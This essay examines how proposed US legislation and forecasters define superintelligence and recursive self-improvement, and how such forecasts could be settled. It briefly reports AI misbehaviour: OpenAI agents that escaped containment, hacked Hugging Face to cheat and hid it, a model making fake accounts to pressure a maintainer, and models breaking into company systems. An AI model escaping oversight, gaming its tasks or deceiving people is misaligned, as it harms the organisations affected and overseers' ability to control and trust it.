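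The first definition requires someone to list the domains and decide when a system leads in most of them, so it is open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any such weighting is arbitrary. The second avoids this problem because a system could meet it while failing at many things a child can do. It resembles Carlsmith's conditions more than Bostrom's. But nobody can safely test whether a system can disempower humanity, so an inspector would have to judge by its component abilities.

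Three weeks earlier, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had set a lower bar in their first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A machine only as capable as a person would have qualified, though most writers would call that AGI and keep "superintelligence" for something beyond it.

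The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. It defines "advanced" by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training, which 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach in about 12 days. Training computation is much easier to check than intelligence, but it doesn't measure what a system can do, since a better training method could produce the same abilities with less computation.

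### The precursor traits

The broadest part of the bill covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", features that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: providing "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

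Several existing systems have one of these traits or come close:

| Precursor trait | Existing example |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | OpenAI's agents, which finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | The Claude models that entered real companies' systems |
| Helping to design weapons | Possibly a narrow program that designs molecules |
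| Deceiving humans | Claude Mythos 5, which made fake accounts to press a maintainer |
| Modifying its own functions | The Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code |

This is Reason's main objection. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems people already use. It would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

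Supporters can reply that they meant to cover existing systems. Sanders pointed to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents also tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Someone who sees this behaviour as a warning will not object that the bill covers those agents. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team.

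Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws on explosives and dangerous germs work the same way. The sponsors compare the bill's maximum sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The list has a different weakness, because its traits vary so much in breadth. Read broadly, "modifying its own functions" would cover Samuel's program, which changed its own weights, and any coding agent that saves a script for later. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But a hospital's model that kept learning from new scans would also be modifying its functions. The bill's general requirement that a precursor could lead to superintelligence might exclude such cases, but it is hard to determine what leads to superintelligence,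 and the list would no longer be enough to settle that.

### Telling recursive self-improvement from ordinary development

In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. Asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once and, Reason notes, never defines it. The narrower bill needs a definition more, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

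The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, is trying to develop guidance on recursive self-improvement. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like". *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, sets out to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and to identify which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

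Comparing configurations reveals differences that a list of traits misses. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix an error in some training software and then checks the correction. Elsewhere, the same model chooses the next experiment, trains a successor and puts it to work without anyone reviewing the result. A list of traits would treat these cases alike because the model's abilities are identical. The cases differ in who chooses the work, who accepts the result and whether the test of "better" stays fixed. Chen, Wang and Qu used roughly these distinctions to sort self-improving systems, most of which still have a person auditing the outcome.

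However, companies could get around a rule based on human review. An employee who has to approve 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Besides checking that a reviewer exists, a regulator would need to know how often reviewers reject changes and whether they catch planted errors.

Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track how far AI is helping to build new AI, without banning self-improvement. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A monitoring law can start with an imperfect definition that is corrected later, but a mistake in a criminal law could send someone to prison or leave the dangerous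 case legal.

### An experiment on the AI effect

A legal definition stays the same until a legislature or a court changes it, but people's own standards can shift after they read the news. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin showed this in *The AI Effect* (2023). They compared people who had read about advances in AI with people who had not, and asked how essential various attributes are to being human. Some were attributes that people think AI shares, such as the ability to compute, and others were attributes that people think it lacks, such as morality. Those who had read about AI rated the attributes it is thought to lack as more essential than the other group did.

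This is better evidence than the chess anecdotes for Hofstadter's suspicion that people want to keep humanity special. Critics who lowered their opinion of chess after Deep Blue may have learned something real about what chess requires. People who read an article about AI learned nothing comparable about morality, yet they came to regard it as more central to being human.

Santoro and Monin's result does not settle the argument about intelligence, though, because they asked what is essential to being human. A person can consistently think that morality matters most in humans and that a machine without it is intelligent. Their result also concerns people raising the value of what machines lack, while the classic complaint is that people lower the value of what machines can do.

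A forecaster who predicts "real intelligence" by 2030 without defining it may find in 2030 that the phrase has come to mean whatever machines still cannot do.

### Two definitions, 69 years apart

Even fixed definitions can produce very different forecast dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

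| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

Both groups in the survey had instructions to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. So the 69-year gap cannot come from slow adoption by employers or from a preference for human jurors. Taken literally, the two questions are about nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation at about the same time.

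The most likely explanation is that the wording changed what the researchers imagined. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate tests, while "every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and teachers, including the unwritten parts of their work. Either answer might be the better one. A headline that AI researchers expected human-level AI in 2047 would have been no more accurate than one with the date 2116.

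In the previous survey, in 2022, the corresponding 50% dates were 2060 and 2164. In one year, the first forecast moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. All of these answers predate the models debated later this decade.

### What the current predictions count

Three prominent statements from the autumn of 2026 give dates within about two years of each other, but they count different things.

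| Source | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Forecast, with a probability of 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 | Expectation, without a probability |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | The company's own goal |

Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean roughly an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg regards his 65% estimate as provisional but is confident the chance is above one half.

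Hassabis sets a higher bar than Legg, so a later date from him is consistent with Legg's. According to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026), Hassabis has proposed a test in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could pass. Unlike with most benchmarks, the system could not have found the answer in its training data. In Chollet's terms, the test comes closer to measuring how a system gains new knowledge than how much it already has. It would be difficult to run, because a single later textbook in the training data would spoil it.

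OpenAI's goal is narrower than either, because an automated AI researcher need not be able to diagnose a patient or run a shop. In September the company said it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". A month later, it estimated that its agents were completing a little under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them. "Intern" is not a precise standard, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. A goal also can't be treated as a probability, because a company may announce one to motivate its staff or attract investors, and it can redirect money and people to meet it.

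None of the three statements is a forecast of recursive self-improvement. An automated researcher might speed up the work once, as a large group of new employees would, and leave the pace steady afterwards.

### How earlier forecasts did

The best guide to how much weight such statements deserve is the accuracy of earlier ones. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects) did worst. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

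The forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

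A reasonable first guess is that Legg and Hassabis are about right, or a little early, since they are company leaders. But the record covers only 18 months, and it tracks revenue and benchmark scores, which everyone can count. The record is also some evidence that the researchers of 2023 gave dates that were too late. It offers little evidence about recursive self-improvement, for which no comparable record exists.

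### Writing a forecast that somebody can settle

A forecast about task performance needs one measurement at one time. It does not matter how the system became good at the task, or whether people, chips or other models deserve the credit. Someone could write it like this:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI system on sale to the public will complete at least 80% of 200 tasks without help, for less than a qualified person would charge. Each task takes such a person about a day. The tasks, which the testers keep secret until the test, come from 20 occupations that people do mainly at a computer. Experts will grade the work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it.

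This forecast can be settled even if everyone disagrees about intelligence. Scores will still vary by chance. A system that succeeds at 80% of such tasks in the long run would usually score between 74% and 86% on a set of 200, so the testers should decide in advance which run counts.

No score of this kind can settle a forecast about self-improvement, however high it is. A company could reach 80% by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, with its models contributing nothing. Self-improvement is a claim about what causes the progress, so testing it requires a comparison between generations with everything else held equal. Recursive self-improvement also requires at least two steps, because one better model might be a single gain that leads nowhere. A forecast could read:

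> By 31 December 2028, an independent tester will show that three successive models, A, B and C, meet two conditions. First, A planned and ran the work that produced B, and B did the same for C, while people could only approve the work or stop it. Second, B improves a starting system more than A does, and C improves it more than B does. The tester measures this by giving each model identical copies of that system and the same computing budget, then averaging the improvement on secret tasks over 16 runs.

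The second condition is the swap test that only four papers in the audit of self-improving systems had carried out with equal budgets. If A adds 4 points on average, B adds 6 and C adds 9, the forecast comes true, provided the first condition also holds. If C adds only 6, the forecast fails, even if C is far better than B at everything else. Repeated runs matter because luck affects each one. If the result of a single run typically varies by 2 points, the average of 16 runs varies by only half a point, so a difference of 2 points between models is unlikely to be chance.

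Either forecast could come true without the other. A company with enough staff and chips could fulfil the first even if its models did nothing to improve one another, and narrow systems that only tuned training software could fulfil the second without being of any use to an accountant. Fulfilling the second would cover only two steps and would not show that *r* is above 1, so anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion would have to require a longer series, with gains that do not shrink.

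Testing the first forecast requires only a product that anyone can buy, but testing the second requires access to a company's unreleased models and to records of who did what. METR had such access at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of METR's evidence. A forecaster should therefore decide beforehand how to resolve the forecast if no company allows the test. Declaring the forecast void would be better than counting it as false, which would treat secrecy as evidence that nothing had happened.
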